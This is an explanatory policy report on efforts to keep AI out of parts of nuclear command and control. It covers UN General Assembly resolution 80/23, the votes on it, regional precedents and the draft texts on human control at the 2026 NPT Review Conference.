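# Setting limits on AI in nuclear decision making through multilateral and bilateral talks

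## Nuclear command systems, AI and what an off-limits zone is

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and equipment that detect an attack on a nuclear-armed state, inform its leaders, and carry and authenticate their orders to nuclear forces. Militaries have run parts of it on computers since the 1950s, and several governments now want to add newer kinds of artificial intelligence (AI). Diplomats, officers and researchers disagree about whether states should promise each other to keep AI out of some parts of the system, which parts, and where states could negotiate such a promise.

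Nine states have nuclear weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, recognises China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States ("the five") as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested a nuclear device before 1967. Of the other four, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, while North Korea joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003. France, the United Kingdom and the United States are the only nuclear-armed members of NATO.

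### From first warning to launch

The United States publishes more about its nuclear command system than any other country, so outsiders can describe that system best. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a briefing for members of the US Congress, gives an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. They have to meet two competing demands, that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and that they never work otherwise.

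A decision under attack would begin with sensor data. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's exhaust, and ground radars then track the missile. Warning crews look for agreement between two sources that rely on different physical principles, so that they do not mistake a fault in one for an attack.

A dedicated network then pools the data from satellites, radars and detectors of nuclear explosions, and its analysts assess whether North America, US forces or allies are under attack. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the conference calls that follow. The first calls assess the warning. If the evidence of a launch grows stronger, a missile attack conference confirms the details and coordinates the response, and a final conference oversees the sending of orders.

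On these calls, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other commanders tell the president what seems to be coming and what the options are. Most of the options are existing war plans, which a military aide who stays close to the president carries in a briefcase called the "football". If time allows, US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces, can prepare an alternative.

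The president then decides alone. Advisers can object, but neither they nor Congress can overrule the order. In a separate paper on launch authority, the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about an order's legality to lead to consultation and changes more often than to refusal. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces the president's sole authority to a 1948 National Security Council paper. The Pentagon reaffirmed that authority in 2024.

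To give the order, the president reads out identifying codes from a card called the "biscuit". The Pentagon's command centre and STRATCOM turn the order into a short encrypted message and send it by several routes at once, including satellite links and very-low-frequency radio, which reaches submerged submarines. Crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold. No one person can complete a critical step, and most US weapons also have electronic locks, called permissive action links, that prevent the weapon from arming without the right code. Hays notes that the designers of these locks meant them to slow the process down to allow a last human check.

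Other states divide the work differently. In India, only a political council can authorise nuclear use, and an executive council advises it (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*). In Britain, the prime minister makes part of the decision before any warning, by writing letters that tell the captains of the missile submarines what to do if they lose all contact with the government.

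### How many minutes

A long-range missile from Russia would reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. If the president wants to launch before the warheads land, every step from the first satellite signal to the launch has to fit into that time. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and decide.

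Nuclear-armed neighbours have less time to assess an incoming missile than states that are farther apart. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles, one of them at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said afterwards that the government had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues cite this remark and infer that Pakistan has a significant incentive to use more AI. The adviser is not a neutral source, but the two countries are so close that the true figure is probably short too.

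The ten-minute figure applies only if a president wants to retaliate before the attack lands. A president can also wait and still be able to retaliate, because bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis and submarines at sea would probably survive. Nuclear use could also begin with a deliberate American order when no missile is in the air, in which case the president sets the timetable. The United States is intentionally vague about its plans. Hays lists three possibilities: launching once sensors have confirmed a large attack, launching after the first detonations, or absorbing the whole attack before choosing a reply. The argument that leaders need faster machines is strongest for the first possibility and weaker for each one after it.

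### Old automation and new AI

In the 1950s, the US air-defence network SAGE used large computers to process radar data, track aircraft and guide interceptors towards them. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, which US engineers designed in the same decade, automatically filtered cluttered radar returns to pick out possible missiles, a job that Hays describes as too hard for unaided operators. From 1970, the satellites of the Defense Support Program automatically recognised the infrared signature of a missile plume. The Soviet Union also had a partly automated satellite system, Oko, which produced a famous false alarm in 1983. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, also lists missile guidance, targeting and the logistics of launch orders among the Cold War uses of automation.

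Nearly all of this was rule-based software. Programmers write down in advance what the machine should do with each kind of input, such as raising an alert if a heat source is brighter than one threshold and moves faster than another. Such a program does well on the kinds of input its programmers expected and badly on others. An engineer can find out why it raised an alert by reading the rule.

In machine learning, developers give a program many examples, such as sensor readings from launches and from harmless events, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until it can tell the two apart, without anyone writing the rule. Early versions could handle only narrow problems. Most of the recent progress has come from deep learning, a form of machine learning that passes data through many layers of simple units loosely modelled on neurons. The largest of these models have billions or even trillions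 of adjustable numbers, and it is very hard to explain why one gave a particular answer.

A large language model, the kind of model that chatbots run on, is a deep-learning model trained on huge quantities of text to predict what comes next. In a command post, it can summarise intelligence reports, answer an officer's questions and draft courses of action, whereas an image classifier that looks for missile launchers does only that one job. A language model writes just as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right.

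Saltini wants a firm line between these kinds of AI because their risks differ so much. The line also matters in practice because Saltini counts rule-based software as AI. Under that definition, a promise to keep "AI" out of missile warning would require governments to switch off a type of program they have relied on for half a century, which no government will do. Anyone drafting a rule therefore has to specify which kinds of AI it covers.

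### What is public and what is secret

The Congressional Budget Office expects sustaining and modernising the US nuclear command system to cost $154 billion between 2025 and 2034, according to the Congressional Research Service. General Anthony Cotton, then commander of STRATCOM, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", with humans keeping authority. His successor, Richard Correll, went further in 2026 remarks in GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, describing a "possibly existential advantage" for the nation that first fully and responsibly harnesses AI for sensing, analysis, planning, logistics and command and control.

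These are statements of intent and do not establish which AI systems are in use. As of January 2026, Hays wrote, the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. Its Missile Defense Agency had experimented with algorithms that help tell missile tracks apart in cluttered conditions. In November 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) described the early-warning systems then in use as semi-automated, and treated better processing, checking and presentation of warnings as improvements AI could bring.

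The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from September 2026, describes the adoption of AI as further along than Hays does. Isabelle Williams writes that AI is already moving into intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support across the nuclear enterprise, while governments have only a limited understanding of the risks. For many of these uses, Williams cites the conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran, and names no nuclear system that contains them. Both accounts can be true, because Hays is writing about the steps where officials confirm an attack or pass on an order, while Williams is writing about everything that feeds into those steps.

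For the other four members of the five, outsiders are mostly guessing, and the better ones admit it. Saltini writes that the five are "probably" considering several uses, which include the following:

- screening possible missile launches before anyone alerts the leadership, and telling one type of attack from another
- searching satellite images for signs that an adversary is preparing to launch
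- merging data from many sensors into one live picture
- comparing possible responses to a threat

Su and colleagues use similar categories: strategic warning, targeting and decision support. They also note that, although China is thought to be building a layered network of radars and satellites that would support a quicker launch, and India has reportedly negotiated with Russia for a long-range warning radar, nobody has yet tied AI directly to either effort.

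Most of the details a negotiator would want are secret. Governments do not publish which models they are testing, what data they are using, or how far a model's output passes through the system before a person reviews it. Even in the United States, the directives for certifying NC3 systems are classified, as is nearly everything about modern weapon locks.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

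Governments usually describe the human role in terms taken from the debate over autonomous weapons. A human is in the loop when the system cannot act until a person approves. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself but a person can stop it. A human is out of the loop when the system acts and nobody can intervene. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* traces "in the loop" to a 2012 Pentagon definition about how weapons in general select targets.

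Each term describes a single function, which is easy to forget when a government applies it to a whole nuclear force. In a warning system, for example, software might discard most radar returns as clutter without anyone seeing them. The remaining returns would produce an alert, which would go up the chain unless a duty officer canceled it. A president would then decide whether to launch. The human would be out of the loop at the first stage, on the loop at the second and in the loop at the third, yet the government could truthfully say that it keeps a human in the loop for nuclear use.

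All five, as well as India and Pakistan, have now made some statement endorsing human control over nuclear weapons. But the Arms Control Association found in July 2026 that states had not agreed on definitions, and that the major nuclear-armed states were holding no active talks on how to put the principle into practice. Su and colleagues suspect that some governments take "human control" to mean a human in the loop, while others take it to mean a human on the loop. If so, the difference is large, and governments might not discover it until they are in a crisis.

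### Three choices that define an off-limits zone

An off-limits zone is a function in nuclear decision making where states agree not to use AI, or not to let it replace a human. To define one, negotiators have to make three choices, which correspond closely to the three factors that Saltini thinks the risk of any given use of AI depends on.

Negotiators must first name the function they want to limit, such as ordering a launch, assessing a warning, drafting options or transmitting messages. A rule for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) as a whole is problematic because states define the term differently. Su and colleagues report that in China it refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command systems, while the American definition covers a much larger set of infrastructure for awareness, planning and decision making. The boundaries are also unclear within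 a single country. According to Hays, one US satellite network for nuclear orders is used mostly for conventional military traffic. An intelligence tool entirely outside the nuclear chain can also shape what a leader believes about an attack.

The second choice is whether a rule covers all software that automates a judgement, only machine learning, or only large language models.

The last part of the definition is the human role, which ranges from doing the work without AI, to approving each output, to supervising the machine with the ability to stop it. A complete definition might say that in the assessment of missile warnings (the function), no deep-learning model (the kind of AI) may issue an alert that a trained officer has not confirmed from the raw sensor data (the human role). If any of the three parts is missing, two governments can agree to the same wording and build quite different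 systems.

Most proposals amount to one of three rules.

Under the narrow rule, only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons. The rule doesn't limit what informs that decision, so AI could assess warnings of an attack and recommend a response as long as a person gives the order.

Under the wide rule, humans also keep control of the actions that inform and carry out that decision, from judging a warning to sending the launch message. AI could still help with these actions but could not take them over.

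Under an exclusion rule, states keep a specific kind of AI out of a specific nuclear function, even with a human supervising. For example, they could ban the use of large language models to assess missile warnings.

### The instruments that could carry a rule

Any of these rules could go into several kinds of instrument, which differ in whose consent they need and in what they bind.

| Instrument | Who must consent | What it binds |
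|---|---|---|
| Political declaration | Only the states that choose to join | Those states, politically and not in law |
| UN General Assembly resolution | A majority of the states voting, or two-thirds on important questions; no state has a veto | No state in law; it is a recommendation to the whole membership |
| Consensus final document of an NPT Review Conference | Every NPT member taking part, since any one of them can block it | NPT members, politically; it does not amend the treaty |
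| Confidence-building measure | The states that take part | Those states, politically or in law, depending on how they write it |
| Treaty | Each state that joins, usually by signature and then ratification | Those states, in law |

A political declaration is the quickest of these to make, because a government can normally join without asking its parliament. The Blueprint for Action is similar. It came out of a 2024 summit in South Korea on responsible military AI and includes a line on human control of nuclear weapons. Saltini describes it as non-binding, and countries that did not endorse it have made no commitment under it.

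General Assembly resolutions on disarmament start in the First Committee, which handles international security and includes every UN member. A large majority there can endorse a norm even if all nine nuclear-armed states object, but it cannot make any of them follow it.

NPT members normally hold a Review Conference every five years and try to agree on a final document by consensus. Lawyers can cite this document as evidence of how the members understand their treaty, which gives it somewhat more weight than an ordinary declaration. India, Israel and Pakistan are not NPT members and do not take part in the conference.

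Confidence-building measures are meant to make it less likely that one state misreads another, and they seldom forbid anything. Examples include the hotline that Moscow and Washington set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers of 1987. For AI, a state might notify other governments that it has changed the software in its warning system, or brief them privately on which functions it reserves for people.

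A treaty is the hardest kind of agreement to reach because it creates legal duties. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty before the president can ratify it. A treaty does not bind states that stay outside it, and many arms control treaties let members withdraw after a few months' notice.

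## The case for a rule through the United Nations

In the UN General Assembly, states without nuclear weapons outnumber the nine that have them by about twenty to one. In 2025 Mexico used that majority to pass a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. Six of the votes against it came from states with nuclear weapons.

The sponsors argue that a nuclear war that began with a faulty warning in one country would harm countries that had no part in the quarrel. In their view, every state therefore has a stake in what machines may do in nuclear decision making and a right to help set the rule. Equatorial Guinea, a co-sponsor, told the First Committee in remarks on a related draft that a nuclear bomb causes global devastation "whichever way the bomb is launched", according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript.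 Zimbabwe, which voted for Mexico's text, argued at the same meeting that nuclear-weapon states must account for their disarmament to "the entire international community".

In 1978, before AI became a concern, the UN General Assembly agreed at a special session on disarmament that all states, not only those with nuclear weapons, should consider proposals for preventing nuclear war. The preamble of its resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), recalls that session.

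Mexico submitted the draft with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, and ten more states joined them, according to the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). Two of the original six have been sites of nuclear tests. The Soviet Union tested weapons in Kazakhstan, and Britain and the United States tested some of theirs on islands that now belong to Kiribati.

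UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) shows that Mexico's delegate, introducing the draft on 30 October 2025, called the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only guarantee against the risk they pose. All the measures in the draft were interim steps until that happened. This mattered to supporters who did not want rules about launching nuclear weapons to make the weapons look acceptable. Zimbabwe said that its vote was not "a license for any use or threat of use", and Iran, which also voted in favour, said that reducing risk cannot replace disarmament.

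### What the resolution asks for

In the preamble, the Assembly worries that decisions driven by AI could weaken human control, distort leaders' understanding of the situation and shorten the time they have to act, above all when they are deciding whether to launch. AI systems can also malfunction, be hacked, reproduce the biases in their training data and "hallucinate", or produce false output that looks sound.

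The Assembly then takes note of promises that some nuclear-armed states had already made. China and the United States had affirmed in November 2024 that humans would control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is the narrow rule. France and the United Kingdom had a policy of human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", which is the wide rule. The preamble ends with possible benefits of AI, mainly for disarmament, such as better verification.

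Four operative paragraphs follow.

In paragraph 1, the Assembly demands "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they use AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated. "Demands" is the strongest verb in the resolution, but it creates no legal duty. The paragraph is not addressed to particular states, so it applies to North Korea as much as to the United States.

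In paragraph 2, which is more specific, the Assembly urges "nuclear-weapon States" that have not yet done so to adopt and publish policies and doctrines that commit them to keeping command systems containing AI under human control and oversight, and to ensuring that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asks them to put these commitments into practice and tell "relevant forums" how they have done so, though this reporting is voluntary and subject to an exception for national security. The paragraph is also vague about which countries it covers. The NPT reserves the term "nuclear-weapon State" for five countries, but India also uses it for itself, so India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan could each read the paragraph as applying to them or not.

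Paragraph 3 asks the UN's disarmament bodies, meetings of the parties to relevant treaties, and other multilateral and regional forums to develop common understandings and confidence-building measures. It gives no forum the lead and sets no deadline. Mexico presented this restraint as an advantage, telling the Committee that the draft set up no new mechanism or process and would cost the UN nothing.

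Paragraph 4 puts the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's next session, the 81st. It is the only operative paragraph the Assembly could carry out by itself.

Paragraph 1 of the resolution covers more than the wide rule, because it applies to the entire command system. But the human role it describes is weak, since a government could count having a human on the loop as control and oversight.

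The second commitment in paragraph 2 is close to the narrow rule, except that it uses the odd verb "initiate." Software that recommends a launch to a president has not made a decision, but people could disagree about whether it has "initiated" one.

The text contains no exclusion rule and does not define AI. Both main paragraphs rest on the assumption that some states will put AI into these systems. The sponsors settled only one of the three choices that define an off-limits zone, the function it covers (all of NC3).

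### Who voted for it and who did not

The First Committee adopted the draft on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. It also voted separately on the preamble's list of AI's technical weaknesses and on the new agenda item. The Central African Republic joined the eight opponents in the Assembly vote on 1 December, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Argentina and Burundi were the only other opponents without nuclear weapons.

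| State | AI's technical weaknesses (Committee) | New agenda item (Committee) | Whole text (Committee) | Whole text (Assembly) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Not among the opponents |
| France | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| India | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Not among the opponents |
| Israel | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| North Korea | Abstained | Abstained | Against | Against |
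| Pakistan | For | Abstained | Abstained | Not among the opponents |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| United Kingdom | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| United States | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| All states (for, against, abstaining) | 94, 8, 47 | 101, 7, 43 | 115, 8, 44 | 118, 9, 44 |

Pakistan told the Committee that it had voted for the agenda item, but the official record has it abstaining.

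None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the whole text, and neither did any of their NATO allies. All 29 NATO members without nuclear weapons of their own abstained in the Committee, making up about two-thirds of the abstentions. The four European Union members outside NATO (Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta) all voted in favour. Governments' opinions about AI are unlikely to match alliance membership by coincidence, so loyalty to nuclear-armed allies probably explains many of these votes. However, Australia voted in favour even though it also relies on American nuclear protection.

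Mexico's resolution looks stronger when compared with another that the Assembly passed the same day, on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. That 2017 treaty bans the weapons outright for its members, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The vote on the treaty resolution was 119 to 45, with 12 abstentions. Mexico's resolution had almost the same number of supporters but 36 fewer opponents. One likely reason is that it does not mention the treaty. France, for instance, said it would abstain on a Japanese disarmament resolution because of references to the treaty.

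### The reasons governments gave

France explained its vote on behalf of itself, the United Kingdom and the United States. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 22nd plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate said the text "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI and repeated the three countries' commitment to the wide rule. China found "commendable elements" in the draft but thought it overemphasised the risks. India argued that AI might improve nuclear command systems and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. Japan abstained on similar grounds, and even Australia would have liked more about the opportunities.

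This complaint has some merit. For example, the text doesn't mention that AI might catch a false alarm, a benefit its critics could fairly expect it to include. But the fault is easy to correct, and the sponsors would give up little by adding a sentence about better warning. If France, Britain and the United States still voted no after that change, it would be clear that balance was not their main concern.

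Definitions are a harder problem. Russia called the initiative premature because states share no definition of AI or of human control, so any commitment could be interpreted in many ways. It also argued that the discussion should be mainly among states with nuclear weapons. India, too, pointed to concepts with no agreed meaning. Switzerland voted yes but criticized the text for not addressing what is special about human control of nuclear weapons or setting out concretely how the follow-up should proceed. It abstained on the list of technical weaknesses because the list seemed to mix ordinary digital risks, such as intrusion, with those specific to AI.

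These critics are right about the wording, but that may not be a reason to vote no, since paragraph 3 calls for the same "common understandings" that Russia and India find missing. States cannot start discussing a commitment if they must first agree on definitions and nobody convenes a forum for doing so.

Several governments objected to the subject itself. China said that the text touched on sensitive matters, including NC3, without regard for the legitimate concerns of nuclear-weapon states. Pakistan noted that nuclear-armed states have different practices about publishing such information. It also thought the draft was too narrow, because AI tools outside the nuclear command system can also cause escalation. It had in mind decision-support software and fully autonomous systems in regions where nuclear weapons exist. Russia did not want the nuclear question separated from the wider question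 of strategic stability. Egypt, a supporter, wanted to discuss AI in the entire life cycle of nuclear weapons.

Mexico therefore could not have satisfied everyone by redrafting. Saying less about command systems might have pleased China and going beyond them might have pleased Pakistan, but a wider text would have touched on even more military secrets.

North Korea and Israel gave the Committee no explanation of their votes on this text in the three meetings that dealt with it.

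The Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI in general on the same day, and the votes on it help to explain why different states objected to the nuclear one. The general resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Russia, Israel, North Korea and the United States opposed both. The American vote fits Washington's broader resistance to global governance of AI. Britain and France neither opposed the general resolution nor abstained on it, so their objection seems to be specifically to a UN text about nuclear command.

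### What has happened since

The general resolution set up informal exchanges in Geneva for states to discuss a report by the UN secretary-general, proposals for new norms and possible next steps. Delegations met there in June 2026. We found no record of what they said about nuclear command, and the UN's summary of the mandate does not specifically mention the subject.

A search in early December 2026 also found no record of what the 81st session had done with its new agenda item. The session may still have acted on it. The First Committee takes up its drafts in October and November, and the Assembly usually votes on them in December.

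The parties to the prohibition treaty ended a conference at UN headquarters on 4 December 2026 with an appeal to keep nuclear weapons under human control because of the risks of AI, according to a report in the Mexican newspaper Periódico Zócalo, *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026). The nuclear powers did not attend, and the 75 parties have already given up nuclear weapons, so the appeal does not limit any country's arsenal. But one of the treaty meetings mentioned in paragraph 3 has now taken up the subject, about a year after the Assembly asked for that.

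### The Latin American precedent

Nine of the 16 sponsors of resolution 80/23 are Latin American or Caribbean states, and all nine belong to the Treaty of Tlatelolco. The treaty, opened for signature in 1967, made Latin America and the Caribbean the first populated region to ban nuclear weapons from its territory. The region's diplomats regard it as proof that states without nuclear weapons can write rules and then get nuclear-armed states to accept them.

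The treaty's members promise each other not to acquire or host nuclear weapons. In a separate agreement, Protocol II, the nuclear-weapon states promise to respect the zone and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members. All five had ratified the protocol by 1979, including China and France, which did not join the NPT until 1992. Mexico reminded the First Committee in 2025 that these promises came before the NPT and do not depend on it.

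A rule on AI could follow this example in two ways, neither of which is in the resolution. More modestly, the 33 members of the agency in Mexico City that oversees the treaty could agree on what they mean by human control, put the same written questions to each of the five and publish the answers. This would fit the "regional forums" of paragraph 3 and would need no new treaty. More ambitiously, nuclear-armed states could promise the region, in a new protocol, that no machine would decide to use a nuclear weapon.

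The United States might find a regional promise easier to make than a global one. In October 2025 its delegate told the First Committee that a single worldwide assurance against nuclear attack was "problematic if not impossible". The delegate explained that with an assurance for a particular zone, a nuclear-weapon state can take into account the region's stability and what the zone's members have promised in return.

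That reasoning doesn't apply well to AI, however. A state that promises not to attack Mexico can keep the option of attacking other countries, but it can't keep humans in charge of its command system only for the missiles that might be aimed at Mexico, because the same satellites, officers and communication links serve all of its targets. A promise to the region would therefore cover the whole system, and the state would lose the flexibility that makes regional assurances attractive to Washington.

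Nuclear-armed states can also take decades to sign such protocols. Southeast Asian states signed a similar treaty in 1995. In a debate 30 years later, France said that it, the United Kingdom and the United States were still looking for "a common path towards signature" of the treaty's protocol. China said it was willing to be among the first to sign. Even when nuclear-armed states ratify a protocol, they may attach reservations. Brazil complained in the same debate that reservations to existing protocols undermine their purpose.

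### Whether a rule matters if the armed states reject it

Many people initially think a resolution like this changes nothing, because the governments that run nuclear command systems did not vote for it. There is a good deal in the record to support that view.

Mexico softened its text to try to win those governments over. Egypt regretted that the sponsors had given up "a considerable portion" of the draft's ambition on disarmament and that the nuclear-weapon states still did not support it. The concessions may have helped with other countries, and Switzerland credited them with broadening support, but none of the nine voted for the text. In July 2026, seven months after the Assembly's vote, the Arms Control Association noted the absence of talks.

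Nuclear-armed states also know how to stop a majority's views from becoming law. When many states behave in a certain way because they believe the law requires it, the practice can become customary international law, which binds even states that have signed no treaty on the matter. France, the United Kingdom and the United States told the Committee that they reject any argument that the prohibition treaty contributes to such law. Israel and Pakistan made similar statements. They could all raise the same objection if anyone tried to base a customary rule on resolution 80/23.

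The sponsors reply that a resolution can work without binding anyone, by creating an expectation that governments then have to respond to. Australia called the text an "important demand signal" about human control and about openness on nuclear policy.

The explanations of vote are modest evidence that this happens. Five of the nine (France, India, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States) publicly committed to human control while explaining why they would not support the text. None of the governments that spoke defended letting a machine decide. The statements by India and Pakistan have some value because neither country has a seat at NPT conferences, so they have fewer occasions to state such a policy in front of other governments. But the commitments were easy to make. None of the five went beyond the narrow or wide rule in its explanation, and none described a procedure for putting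 its policy into effect, which paragraph 2 calls for.

The other half of the reply is that the debate will come up again. Belgium, Canada and Japan abstained on the whole text but voted to keep the subject on the agenda, so some American allies that would not endorse the rule still support discussing it. Repetition also seems to bother the states the resolutions are aimed at. Citing efficiency, the United States asked sponsors of the Committee's annual nuclear resolutions to reintroduce them every two or three years instead, to avoid "the same contentious votes every year". If sponsors agreed, the pressure that Mexico is counting on would weaken.

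Nuclear testing is probably the best case for judging how much a norm can do without legal force. The Assembly adopted the text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, after India had blocked it in the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that works by consensus. By October 2025, 187 states had signed the treaty and 178 had ratified it, but it had not entered into force because some of the states whose ratification it requires had not ratified it. The most recent nuclear test explosion at that point was North Korea's, in 2017. India, which never signed, told the Committee that it keeps a voluntary moratorium. The norm began with an Assembly vote over the objection of a state it was meant to cover, and it has coincided with decades of restraint by nearly every state even though it is not legally in force.

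The comparison with the test ban makes resolution 80/23 look stronger than it is, for two reasons. First, all five recognised nuclear-weapon states helped to negotiate the test ban and signed it, but none of them voted for Mexico's text. Second, nuclear tests are hard to hide. A worldwide network of sensors detects underground explosions, so a government that breaks the norm can expect other governments to find out within hours. No such network monitors software in command posts, so when a state tells the First Committee that humans are in control, other delegations have no comparable way to check.

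## The case for agreement at the NPT Review Conference

Mexico's resolution passed without a yes vote from any nuclear-armed state. A final document of the NPT Review Conference can pass only if every member taking part accepts it, including China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Supporters of this route see that requirement as its main attraction. If the document included a sentence on AI, all five would have agreed to it in front of nearly every country that has renounced nuclear weapons.

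The first three drafts at the conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, included such a sentence. The president removed it on 21 May, and the conference ended the next day without a final document.

### How the conference writes its text

A preparatory committee normally meets in each of the three years before a Review Conference. According to *NPT Review Conference 2026*, from MP-IDSA, a defence research institute in New Delhi, these sessions choose officers, set the agenda and begin debate on substantive issues.

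Governments submit two kinds of paper to the conference. In a national report, a member describes what it has done to carry out the treaty, and the five nuclear-weapon states use theirs to describe their nuclear policies. In a working paper, one or more members propose what the conference should conclude. Many working papers are worded like a final outcome document so that the conference president can copy from them. One posted by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) includes a sentence calling on the five to report back in 2028.

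At the conference, delegations make opening statements and then divide the work among three main committees. The first covers disarmament and international peace and security, so AI in nuclear command falls to it (agenda items reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies briefing book, 2026). The president drafts the whole document, hears objections and revises it until nobody seems likely to object.

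The 2026 president, Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam, issued a complete draft after only ten days. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Clock Ticks Down*, calls this highly unusual. The early draft gave the committees two more weeks to argue over specific wording.

On 18 May, Viet began to take the members through the third draft paragraph by paragraph. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026), Russia asked him to strike the words "disarmament and" from the first paragraph of the preamble. China agreed with Russia and wanted to add "and development" at the end. South Africa and Mexico wanted to keep the order of the paragraph, while the Philippines preferred Viet's wording but liked China's addition. The draft had 111 more paragraphs. The next day, some members asked to close the meeting to observers, and the account of the discussion in *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 7* (2026),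 a newsletter by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, stops at paragraph 14.

A member that wants to stop the document may not have to object openly, because the president can decline to put the draft forward if he expects an objection. Members also accept or reject the document as a whole, so a sentence on AI that everyone supports will fail if two governments cannot agree on a paragraph about something else.

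### Why supporters would still use it

The treaty has 191 parties, most of which agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for a promise by the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to pursue disarmament. That bargain gives the other parties stronger grounds than they have in the General Assembly to ask how the five control their arsenals, and makes it harder for the five to reply that the matter is none of their business.

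The conference also has a reporting system, which Mexico's resolution lacks. The five nuclear-weapon states could add a page on human control to the reports they already write for the NPT.

Human control would fit easily into the conference's existing work on reducing nuclear risks. Before the 2026 conference, the Philippines delivered a joint statement on behalf of 35 states about the risk of nuclear conflict (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). The 2026 drafts listed many possible measures, such as keeping weapons at lower levels of alert and notifying other states of certain activities.

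The best argument for seeking agreement at the Review Conference may be how long agreed language lasts. The conference last agreed on a substantive final document in 2010. Sixteen years later, Egypt, speaking for the Arab states, still cited that document in criticizing the new draft and objected to any step back from it. The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026) reports that the vast majority of members praised the draft for reaffirming earlier commitments. If one final document included a sentence on human control, later conferences would start from it.

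Even a perfect agreement would leave out the four nuclear-armed states that do not take part in the conference. Two of them, India and Pakistan, may be the most tempted to automate because they would have so little warning of an attack from each other.

### The failure in 2022

The draft that members considered in August 2022 already had a paragraph on emerging technologies, and France, the United Kingdom and the United States had submitted a working paper that included their commitment to human control. According to Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, the draft failed because Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine. Neither the paragraph nor the working paper contributed to the failure. The previous conference, in 2015, failed because the United States blocked consensus over a proposed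 meeting on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

By 2026, NPT review conferences had gone 16 years without agreeing on a final document, and the two conferences held in that time had both failed over regional disputes. In *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting*, an account of the last preparatory session, Kimball (2025) found little room for optimism a year before the 2026 conference.

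### The 2026 text on human control, draft by draft

As president, Viet issued five texts, a "zero draft" and four revisions. (Some accounts count four because they leave out the first or the last.) The language on human control first appeared in the zero draft, after several groups of states had proposed something similar. No single delegation is on record as its author.

| Draft | Date in May 2026 | On human control | On AI and other new technology |
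|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | 6 | Calls for effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times | Asks for measures against risks from emerging technologies, including interference with command and control |
| Revision 1 | 13 | Kept | Names "in particular artificial intelligence" |
| Revision 2 | 17 | Calls for "full and effective" human control at all times | Still seeks to reduce risks from AI |
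| Revision 3 | 21 | Removed | Lists "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" among possible topics |
| Revision 4 | 22 | Absent | Same phrase as revision 3 |

The Arms Control Association reported the first version and, in *Into the Final Week*, the new reference to AI in the second. Two independent accounts report the removal. Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, compared revisions 2 and 3 on the day revision 3 came out. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compared the zero draft with revision 4 and found the same text missing.

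The exact wording determines which rule the conference was discussing. "Human control over nuclear weapons" could mean anything from a person giving the launch order to people running the whole command system. Several delegations found the zero draft too weak and wanted it to require human control over decisions to use the weapons.

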